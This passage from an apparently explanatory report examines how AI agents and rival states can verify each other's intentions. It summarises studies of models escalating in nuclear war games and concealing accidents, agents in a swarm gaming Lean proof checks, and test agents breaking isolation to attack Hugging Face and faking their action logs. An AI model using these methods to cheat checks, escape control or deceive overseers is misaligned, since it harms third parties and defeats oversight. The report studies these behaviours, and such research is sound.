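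No model ever chose one of the eight concessions. Payne calls this alarming, but under these rules a concession usually lost ground. A model that escalated may also have been playing its assigned role well. One of the two leaders was described as unpredictable and dramatic, so a model that boasted of its unpredictability in that role was following its instructions. Payne acknowledges that 21 games are too few for statistical confidence in all the findings and that newer models would soon replace these three, as they since have.

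**Deadlines.** The change in GPT-5.2's behaviour under deadlines is harder to dismiss, because much the same scoring applied throughout. It lost all four of its games against other models without a deadline and won six of the eight with one. If those six wins had fallen at random among the twelve games, there would be a 3% chance of all six being in games with a deadline. The average score of its actions also rose from 78 to 200 with a deadline. But the scenarios with deadlines described graver dangers too, so the deadline may not be the whole cause.

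In one game, GPT-5.2 made a nuclear threat in turn 18 but launched only a conventional operation. In turn 19, with the deadline in turn 20, it chose a campaign of nuclear strikes. Gemini had noticed that GPT-5.2 tended to do less than it announced, and had predicted a conventional attack. GPT-5.2 may not have planned this from the start. The models of repeated games in earlier sections predict that a reputation loses its value as the end approaches, and with a fixed deadline both sides know when the end will come.

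Before that change, GPT-5.2's restraint had put it at a disadvantage. According to Payne, rivals escalated because they expected it not to respond. Barasz and colleagues found the same weakness in programs that always cooperate.

**Accidents.** At the nuclear level, the simulation sometimes replaced a model's chosen action with a more extreme one and told only that model. This happened in 46 turns across 18 of the 21 games. No model ever told its rival that an escalation was accidental, and rivals treated the accidents as deliberate. Payne suggests that the models may have preferred to keep their rivals guessing. An honest explanation might not have helped much, because a model that had escalated on purpose could have said the same thing.

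### Whether a model behaves the same way twice

Payne had found similar differences between models in 2025, when he and Baptiste Alloui-Cros ran tournaments of repeated prisoner's dilemmas and recorded nearly 32,000 decisions. Google's Gemini exploited cooperative opponents and retaliated against those that defected. OpenAI's models kept cooperating and so did very badly against hostile opponents, while Anthropic's Claude adapted to its opponent. Payne sees striking parallels with the nuclear crisis, although the tournaments used older models.

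If each company's models have a lasting character, a peer that knows which model it faces can start with a better estimate of how it will behave. But in the nuclear crisis, a peer that expected GPT-5.2 to stay restrained would have been right only until a deadline approached.

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), a much larger study, tested how consistent models are by asking eight of them to recommend actions in 151 scenarios, about half of which concerned escalation. The researchers varied the country the model was advising and, in the escalation scenarios, sometimes added sentences saying that the country's survival was at stake and raising a nuclear strike as an option. Each model answered every version five times, with the options in random order, which produced about 380,000 answers in total.

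In the escalation scenarios, the models could recommend no escalation, a threat of force or the use of force, and the force could be conventional or nuclear. The share of answers that recommended a nuclear threat or strike ranged from 8% for ERNIE to 23% for GLM, both Chinese models. These rates could be consistent with Payne's simulation, in which every game included nuclear signalling, because each game contains many decisions. If each decision had an independent 15% chance of being a nuclear threat or strike, a two-player game of 16 turns, about the average length in the simulation, would have a 99% chance of containing at least one.

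Wording affected the models' choices in Jensen and colleagues' study. Seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often when advising North Korea, and the added sentences raised the nuclear share for three. Payne's scenarios all put the players under heavy pressure, which may have produced more escalation than neutral descriptions would have. Jensen and colleagues, however, asked the models for advice, with no rival to respond and nothing to win.

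All five answers to the same prompt agreed in only 43% of the escalation prompts. Some of the disagreements were small, such as threatening conventional force four times and using it once. Still, this inconsistency is a problem for the proposal that agents let each other examine copies of themselves. If a copy attacks in 10% of runs of a given situation, a peer that runs it five times will see no attack 59% of the time. The peer needs 29 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one. Even with a perfect copy, the peer can learn only how likely an attack is, not whether the original will attack on a particular occasion.

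### Punishment and visible programs

In 2022, János Kramár and colleagues at DeepMind tested whether punishment deters AI agents from breaking agreements. Their agents played the board game Diplomacy, whose rules do not enforce agreements between players. The agents did better when they could agree on joint plans, but an agent that broke its agreements did better still at the others' expense. Kramár and colleagues then built agents that responded to a broken agreement by trying to harm the offender for the rest of the game, which greatly reduced the gain from cheating.

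Agents that had learned when to cheat still gained something from it. They kept almost all their agreements and broke one only when the immediate gain was large and the victim could do little in return, which means L in the deterrence formula was small. The other two factors in the formula favoured the victim as much as possible. Everyone sees every move in Diplomacy, so the victim always knew who had cheated, and Kramár and colleagues had programmed the victims to retaliate, so retaliation was certain. Outside a board game, peers cannot count on cheating being detected or on victims retaliating.

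Language models can also play games by writing programs that read each other's code, as Tennenholtz's programs do. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner had models write such programs for social dilemmas. Some programs cooperated, some pursued only the highest score and some were deceptive. An agent that publishes its code can therefore still be deceptive, and its opponent still has to understand the code. A short program is far easier to read than the network that wrote it, but like FairBot's proof, it covers only one game.

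### Cheats and whistleblowers in a swarm

In September 2026, Google DeepMind published a case study of a swarm, a large group of AI agents working together. *Can AI agents police each other?* (Kumari, 2026) describes how the researchers gave 71 mathematical problems to 100 agents, all running on the model Gemini 3.1 Pro. The agents wrote their proofs in Lean, a proof-checking system, and shared a public message board, private messages and a library of accepted proofs. Their instructions forbade cheating. Once the system accepted a proof, it closed that problem to the other agents.

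The agents had correctly solved 37 problems when one of them found a way to cheat. It could redefine the symbols in a problem so that the statement it had to prove became trivial, and the automatic checks accepted the result. Over about 27 minutes, other agents learned the trick from the library and from private messages. The agents then used it to pass the checks on the remaining 34 problems.

According to Kumari, about 9% of the agents became cheats, and another 5% followed the rules at first but later joined them. About 24% became whistleblowers, and 62% never learned of the trick. Some honest agents that lost problems to false proofs came to treat the automatic checks as the real rules.

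The whistleblowers investigated on their own initiative. One found the altered symbols in the library after losing a hard problem to a false proof. It warned others, filed bug reports and stopped working until someone fixed the system. Another tested the flaw, confirmed that false proofs could pass, posted a warning on the public board and left. Others proposed better checks or argued that the cheaters should lose their credit and the affected problems should be reopened. The Indian Express also reports boycotts.

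None of this stopped the cheating, even though the whistleblowers outnumbered the cheats. The whistleblowers could not remove a false proof, reopen a problem or penalise anyone, and nobody was watching the feedback channel in real time. In terms of Mohseni's model of policing, the sanction σ was zero, so the number of agents reporting the cheats made no difference. The boycotts may have helped the cheats, since each honest agent that stopped working left one fewer competitor for the remaining problems.

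The warnings also reached few agents. Some of the warnings were on a public board, but if 62 agents never learned of the trick, they never took in any warnings about it either.

The DeepMind researchers propose letting swarms govern themselves, with rules that the members choose together and sanctions that grow with each offence, as The Indian Express reports. They also warn that agents without permitted channels will build hidden ones. But if a report can lead to a penalty, a misaligned agent has a reason to make false reports. That danger is small when the report is about a faulty proof, because any agent can rerun the proof to see what went wrong, but agents can't check an accusation about another agent's goals this way.

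**When warnings work.** The DeepMind study followed only one swarm, so it cannot show what would have happened if the alarms had come earlier. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested this in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents in total. The agents received programming problems that each included one faulty test, which correct code always failed. An agent could honestly submit correct code anyway or report the faulty test, or it could break the instructions and cheat by writing code that gave the wrong answer the test required.

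Most of the experiments used one model, GPT-5.6 Luna. Only 7% of its agents cheated when working alone. In teams, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat that the system had labelled as accepted, compared with 4% of those that had seen only honest work. The model's weights and the rule against cheating were the same throughout. A peer that had tested such an agent alone would have badly misjudged how it behaves in a team.

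Warnings from honest teammates helped if they came early enough. In one experiment, 61 of 80 agents cheated when given a record with a single cheat and no labels. One warning in the team's chat reduced this to 12, and two warnings reduced it to 2. In another experiment, 20% of agents cheated after a warning if the cheat had no label, but 82% cheated if the system had already accepted it. The agents seem to have trusted the system's verdict over a teammate's correct warning. The whistleblowers in DeepMind's swarm also spoke up after the system had begun accepting false proofs.

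A chat message from the cheating agent endorsing its own method had almost no effect, as 53 of 84 agents cheated with the message and 54 without it. An honest warning in the same experiment reduced the number to 18, possibly because it named the faulty test and the rule, and the reader could check both. But Vaid's honest agents only gave true warnings, so the experiments do not show whether agents would have recognized a false one.

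Catching the cheats did not stop them from spreading either. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them also cheated. Vaid offers two explanations: agents may take an accepted cheat as permission, and they may learn from any working cheat how to pass a test that honest code cannot pass. The second would explain why agents copied even rejected cheats.

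Claude Opus 5.5, however, reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. A group that included such agents might police itself better, but Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats more often than one of OpenAI's models did, so the ranking of models may depend on the task. In both Vaid's experiments and the DeepMind swarm, cheating meant gaming an automatic check rather than attacking another agent, so the results are better evidence of how norms spread than of how peers respond to a threat.

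### Why the agents behind the Hugging Face attack believed one another

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of tens of thousands of agents that it meant to keep apart. About 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 took part in breaking into Hugging Face. The three outside researchers mentioned earlier studied the agents' messages and reasoning for *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), a report from METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems. The agents had never dealt with one another, yet within hours they shared out work and relied on one another's findings.

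The agents had good reason to think they wanted the same thing. Many of their tasks were impossible because of mistakes in the test, and agents typically found the message board while looking for a way to cheat, so an agent's presence there was evidence that it had the same problem. A method that fooled the scoring program would help all of them, and one agent's success did not reduce another's score. As in Crawford and Sobel's model, the agents could believe one another because they had little to gain by lying.

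The agents also checked one another's results. When one suggested a way to work out the required answers without doing the tasks, another obtained a genuine answer from its own task and confirmed that it matched the answer the method gave. Later, one agent found a way into Hugging Face's systems. After a second agent repeated the step and posted the result, hundreds of others switched to the attack. When some agents announced a method for faking records of their own actions, several others quickly tried it. These checks tested whether something worked, and none required an agent to judge another's goals.

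Some agents took instructions as well as information. One agent became the main coordinator after the board's founder gave it a file of research and other agents came to regard it as the founder's successor. METR found that 9 of 30 randomly sampled agents had at some point received work that began with this coordinator. The agents also developed shared commands such as "HOLD" and "VETO", though they sometimes stopped cooperating and came into conflict.

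**Appeals to the group.** Some agents risked failing their own tasks to run experiments that would help the others. This resembles a costly signal of goodwill, but many agents thought they had little to lose, because they believed the scoring program would disqualify them for having already seen an answer obtained by cheating. Recruiters sought out and pressured agents with little time left. One recruiter argued that an agent had no score to lose and that its help would save hundreds of others. Agents also had what METR calls a general inclination to help their "peers". Those that joined the attack recognised that it was unethical and outside their task, so their goodwill towards one another did not extend to Hugging Face.

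The agents believed that the scoring program would read the record of their actions and reject answers they had obtained by cheating. They had inferred this from a paper about the test and passed it on to newcomers as fact, and nobody corrected them. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had not set up any such check, so the agents could have submitted the answers they had worked out on the first evening. Instead, they spent days trying to get around the check they expected, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked.

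This belief was hard to test. An agent stopped running once it submitted an answer, so it could not report back, although some agents left programs behind to send information afterwards. Agreement among so many other agents added little evidence, because similar models that had read the same paper were likely to make the same mistake. The agents had better reason to trust one another when one of them had repeated a result than when they had all merely drawn the same conclusion.

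These agents came from one company, ran on a few related models and were all trying to pass the same test. Agents working for rivals would have more reason to deceive each other and less reason to assume they think alike. The evidence about the agents' reasons is also imperfect, because METR had to leave much of the reading to AI systems that it describes as often unreliable, and because a model's written reasoning does not always show why it acted.

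The agents learned to make the record show one command while they ran another, and METR found signs of this in about 7% of the roughly 1,300 records it examined. The cases it noticed were small tests, and it could not rule out that it had missed more skilful fakes. So if an agent offers a rival the log of its own past actions as proof of good behaviour, it may have been able to alter that log. The log is stronger evidence if someone else kept it on a system the agent could not reach.

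## History: rival states that could not verify each other's intentions

Rival states are the best-documented case of near-equals with hidden intentions. Arms-control inspectors stand at the factory gate and keep their own count instead of relying on a rival's records. Two Cold War treaties show how much verification depends on having something to count.

### Missiles and germs

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 required the United States and the Soviet Union to give up all their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. According to the Arms Control Association's *The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty at a Glance*, the two sides destroyed 2,692 missiles. About two-thirds of them were Soviet.

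The United States and the Soviet Union each sent inspectors to watch the other destroy its missiles. According to a history published by the Federation of American Scientists, 129 American teams did this work in the first three years. Each side also kept up to 30 inspectors outside a plant in the other's country that had made missiles. The Soviet plant, at Votkinsk, had made the banned SS-20 and still made the SS-25, a longer-range missile that the treaty allowed. *A Status Report on INF Inspections* (National Academies Press) explains that the Americans insisted on checking what left the plant because the two missiles looked much alike from the outside.

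The Americans could not learn from these inspections what Soviet leaders wanted, because an aggressive Soviet government could have passed them too. But that government would have had fewer weapons afterwards. In the formula from the start of this report, inspection lowered H, the loss from an attack, without necessarily raising p, the probability of good intentions. With c = 10, halving H from 100 to 50 lowers the required p from 0.9 to 0.8.

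The inspections ended in 2001, as the treaty provided. The United States later accused Russia of building a banned cruise missile, which Russia denied. The Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* describes a meeting at which both sides raised complaints and resolved nothing. The United States withdrew from the treaty in 2019.

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 had no inspectors. A state that suspected cheating could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Soon after signing, the Soviet Union expanded its weapons programme behind a network of supposedly civilian laboratories called Biopreparat. In 1979 anthrax from a military plant in Sverdlovsk killed at least 66 people, and Soviet officials blamed bad meat. A senior scientist who defected to Britain in 1989 described the programme,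 and Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted to it in 1992.

The United States renounced biological weapons in 1969 and destroyed its stocks. Ken Alibek, once deputy head of Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, recalled that he and his colleagues did not believe it. The American statement was true, but they had no way to check it and assumed the Americans were hiding a programme like their own.

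Inspectors would have had a harder job with germs than with missiles, because the Biological Weapons Convention allows states to keep dangerous microbes for peaceful or protective purposes. The same fermenter can be legal in a vaccine factory and illegal in a weapons plant, depending on its purpose, which an inspector cannot see. AI weights present the same difficulty and are even easier to copy and hide. Chips and data centres are more like missiles, because inspectors can count them. Rivals could therefore verify an AI developer's computing power long before they could verify its AI's goals.

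### Why nuclear deterrence did not need trust

The United States did not need to know whether Soviet leaders wanted to attack, as long as those leaders expected to lose more than they gained by attacking. Suppose an attacker would gain 100 units of value from a successful first strike and lose 1,000 if the other side retaliated. A retaliation risk of just over 10% would then be enough to deter the attacker.

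Missile submarines made it very hard to bring the risk below that level. If an attacker has an independent 80% chance of finding and sinking each of ten submarines, at least one survives 89% of the time. The victim also usually knows whom to retaliate against, because radar and satellites can trace a missile to its launch site. AI agents of similar power would only partly meet these conditions.

| Condition | Nuclear rivals | AI agents of similar power |
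|---|---|---|
| The victim can still retaliate | Yes, with hidden submarines and mobile launchers | Possibly, if it keeps copies and computers in many places |
| The victim knows who attacked | Usually, for missiles | Often not, because hackers can work through other people's machines |
| The attacker cannot hide what it values | Yes, its cities | Only if it cares about people, companies or fixed property |
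| Each side can estimate the other's strength | Roughly, by counting weapons | Partly, because chips are countable but better algorithms are not |
| The victim has time to check an alarm | Yes, if its forces can survive a first strike | Only if it can survive without responding at once |

AI could also weaken deterrence between states. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) mentions sensors that make the ocean transparent, systems that locate mobile launchers, and missile defences good enough to stop retaliation. A transparent ocean would expose all ten submarines together, so their chances of survival would no longer be independent, and having many would add little protection.

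### A race without a second strike

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that a race to build AGI offers no second strike at all. In his model, two states compete to deploy it first. Deployment costs the leader I. With probability π the AI is aligned and produces a value of V, of which the follower gets a share S. Otherwise it causes a disaster that costs each side D, whichever of them deployed it. On average the two sides get

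leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

follower: SπV − (1 − π)D.

A state would rather lead than follow when the first amount is larger. The expected cost of disaster, (1 − π)D, appears in both and cancels out, which leaves

V > I / ((1 − 2S)π).

Suppose π = 0.8, I = 10, D = 100 and the winner takes everything, so S = 0. Each state then prefers leading to following when V exceeds 12.5, but the leader expects to gain from deployment only when V exceeds 37.5. If V is 20, the leader expects to lose 14 and the follower 20. Both would rather lead, so one deploys an AI that leaves both worse off. Tan calls the range between the two thresholds the "suicide region". If D rises to 1,000, the upper threshold rises to 262.5 but the lower one stays at 12.5, so a worse disaster widens the region without deterring either state.

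Tan contrasts this with a nuclear standoff, which differs only in that a state that holds back keeps the peace and loses nothing. The cost of disaster then no longer cancels out. If π is the chance that a first strike succeeds, then with the same numbers, attacking is worthwhile only above 37.5, or above 262.5 when D is 1,000.

Tan assumes that the race is under way and that the rival will deploy. He contrasts his model with one by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which states first choose whether to race, and a severe enough disaster can make mutual restraint stable. A small change to Tan's example connects the two models. Suppose that when one state waits, the other deploys with probability w, and that both get 0 if neither deploys. With V = 20 and D = 100, a state loses 20w on average if it waits and 14 if it deploys, so it should deploy only if w exceeds 0.7. With D = 1,000, w must exceed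 0.97. A worse disaster therefore does deter deployment, unless each side is almost sure that the other will deploy.

A state that can show it is not about to deploy might therefore calm its rival without proving anything about its own goals. Waiting would also make deployment safer. Tan assumes that more safety research raises π, with diminishing returns. By his formula, doubling the research time in the example raises π from 0.8 to 0.96, which turns the leader's expected loss of 14 into an expected gain of 5.2.

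Suppose each state thinks its own AI has an 80% chance of being aligned but its rival's has only a 75% chance. The threshold for deploying first then falls from 12.5 to 6.25. If the disaster is worse, with D at 200, the threshold falls to zero, so in this case a worse disaster speeds up the race. Good evidence that the rival's AI is just as safe would remove the extra pressure to deploy first.

Tan also considers agreements that give the loser part of the prize. In the original example, giving the loser 40% raises the threshold to 62.5, the point at which deployment benefits the two states taken together. A partly aligned winner might share that much voluntarily, but this would slow the race only if the loser expected it beforehand.

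Tan expects monitoring to calm the race while both states are far from AGI, because each can see that it has time. Near the end, monitoring could intensify the race, because a state that sees its rival about to win may rush out an unsafe system of its own. He therefore recommends combining monitoring with a shared prize.

### Sabotage in place of retaliation

A state that fears losing could also attack its rival's project before it is finished. Hendrycks and colleagues build a theory of deterrence on this possibility and call it *Mutual Assured AI Malfunction*, or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction. They expect any state that bids for AI dominance to face sabotage, and think knowing this will discourage states from trying.

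Hendrycks and colleagues describe a series of increasingly serious actions that a state could take against a rival's AI project. It begins by spying on the developer's messages and staff. It might then secretly corrupt the training of a model or make chips fail more often, and after that openly attack data centres or their power plants with malware. Missile strikes come next, and finally threats to targets unrelated to AI. They argue that MAIM already describes the position of the leading AI powers, because data centres are hard to protect. Building one deep underground could take three to five times as long, and saboteurs could strike during construction.

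Hendrycks and colleagues want states to preserve this vulnerability deliberately. The United States and the Soviet Union did something similar in 1972, when they limited their missile defences so that neither could expect to escape retaliation. The researchers also recommend agreeing on what each step of the ladder means, building data centres far from cities and allowing inspections. An AI inspector might one day report whether a project follows the rules without revealing its secrets, but both sides would still have to trust the inspector.

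Arnold (2025) points out in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* that MAIM relies on preventive sabotage, whereas nuclear deterrence relies on retaliation. A state can wait until it has been attacked to retaliate, but it has to decide whether a project is dangerous before sabotaging it, which brings back the problem of hidden intentions. The less a state loses by sabotaging a project, the worse that problem becomes. If secrecy reduces c, the loss from acting first, from 10 to 1 and H is 100, the minimum p at which a peer should leave a project alone rises from 0.9 to 0.99.

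Arnold doubts that states can observe each other's progress well enough. Chips and data centres are visible, but a new algorithm may matter as much. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials with a strong model built at relatively low cost. A breakthrough could come faster than spies can report it, and they would have to watch many laboratories, often with several sites each. Their spying may look like an attempt to steal technology, and rivals may plant false information to hide their progress.

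A state may lose everything if it misses a rival's real bid for dominance, but it may start a conflict if it sabotages a harmless project. Suppose one project in 20 is a real bid, and intelligence services flag 90% of real bids and 10% of the rest. Only about a third of the flagged projects would then be real bids. Training runs also sometimes fail for no obvious reason, which helps saboteurs hide but could lead a state to mistake an ordinary failure for an attack. The rivals in Payne's simulated crises treated even accidental escalations as deliberate.

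### A temporary defence

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, give deterrence qualified support. They reject the assumption that a rival is certain to race, and argue that a state that races makes its rival more likely to do so. In Tan's example, a state's own conduct would then affect w.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum illustrate their view with a payoff table in which each state gets 3 if neither races and 1 if both do. If only one races, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. They give racing alone no higher payoff than mutual restraint because they doubt that the winner could dominate the loser and expect racing to increase the risk of catastrophe. But if its rival races, a state gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. Racing is therefore the better choice if there is even a small chance that the rival will race, unless deterrence or an agreement changes the payoffs.

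Deterrence could do so for a while, in their view, and give researchers more time to work on alignment. It would not stop progress for good, because better chips and algorithms will eventually make huge data centres unnecessary. If AI projects become resistant to hackers, missiles may be the only way left to threaten them. Deterrence also fails if one government doesn't realise that the others are prepared to act. And states that train AI systems to outmanoeuvre their adversaries may make those systems more inclined to seek power.

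Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cannot say whether deterrence or racing carries the greater risk of nuclear war. They prefer international agreements, with verification to reveal cheating and enforcement to penalize it. They acknowledge that there are few concrete proposals for penalties severe enough to outweigh the rewards of winning the race.

### What a dominant state could promise

A state that expects to win may want to reassure the others. The simplest promise that Patell and Guest consider for a dominant United States is a public pledge, which would put the country's reputation at stake. But voters may not mind their leaders breaking a promise to an adversary, and a dominant state may not care what other states think of it.

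Patell and Guest suggest several measures to strengthen the pledge. American developers could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that set out how their AI systems should behave. The government could appoint leaders known for restraint and let more members of Congress oversee secret weapons programmes. Congress could demand a say before any first strike, including a covert one. Each measure is weak by itself, but a government that wanted to break the pledge would have to overcome all of them.

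Their more speculative proposals would penalize breaking the promise or make breaking it impossible. Under one, the United States would keep many of its AI chips in a country it does not control and use them remotely. The host could seize or destroy them if the United States attacked anyone. This arrangement would not lose its effect on a fixed date, as a deposit with a set return date would. Other proposals are weapons that work only after an enemy attack and a mechanism that automatically disables important American assets after an American first strike. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran included a similar automatic penalty, since UN sanctions would return after a complaint unless the Security Council voted to keep them suspended.

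Patell and Guest model such penalties. Let V_D be what an aggressive state would gain by using its advantage against a rival, and m the penalty for doing so after promising not to. In the basic model, restrained and aggressive states both make the promise, so the rival learns nothing about their goals from it. But if m is at least as large as V_D, even an aggressive state does best to keep its promise, so the rival is safe with either type of state.

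In the hardest case, the rival is sure that the United States will gain a decisive advantage and would want to use it. V_D might then exceed anything a state could put at risk. A deposit that looks enormous today might be trivial after years of AI-driven growth, and a dominant state might take it back by force.

Intentions may also change. Patell and Guest calculate that if a rival would lose V_B to an aggressive state and c in a preventive war, it should tolerate a risk of at most c/V_B that a restrained state turns aggressive. If c = 10 and V_B = 100, the limit is 10%. They also apply this limit to promises backed by penalties, but under their payoffs a penalty of at least V_D would still restrain a state that had turned aggressive, as long as the temptation had not also grown.

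Reassurance is easier when the rival doubts that the United States can gain a decisive advantage. Suppose the rival sees a 50% chance that such an advantage is possible, a 50% chance that the United States would then get it, and a 30% chance that the United States would use it aggressively. The overall risk is 7.5%, below the 10% limit, so the rival does not attack. If it became certain that the advantage was possible and that the United States would get it, the risk would be 30% and the rival would attack, even though its opinion of American intentions had not changed.

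### Where the comparison breaks down

AI agents may eventually be able to prove more about their intentions than states ever could. They might be able to run copies of one another through a thousand test crises, read one another's aims from their files, or merge. Inspectors could do none of this with the Soviet and American governments. But copying also makes cheating easier, because an agent that deletes a dangerous program in front of an inspector may still have a copy elsewhere, while a state that destroys a missile no longer has that missile.

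States also consist of many people who can defect, as the scientist from Biopreparat did. Copies of a single AI may keep a secret better, although the whistleblowers in Google DeepMind's swarm ran on the same model as the agents that cheated.

The historical record is small, and inspection was not the only difference between the two treaties. By 1987 the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, wanted to end the arms race, which may explain why he both accepted inspectors and gave up the missiles. The absence of nuclear war is also weak evidence that the risk was low. The world has had at least two nuclear powers since 1949. If the risk of nuclear war had been 3.8% in each of those 77 years, there would still have been a 5% chance of avoiding it. AI agents may deal with one another thousands of times a day, so a risk that states happened to survive for decades could be far too high for them.
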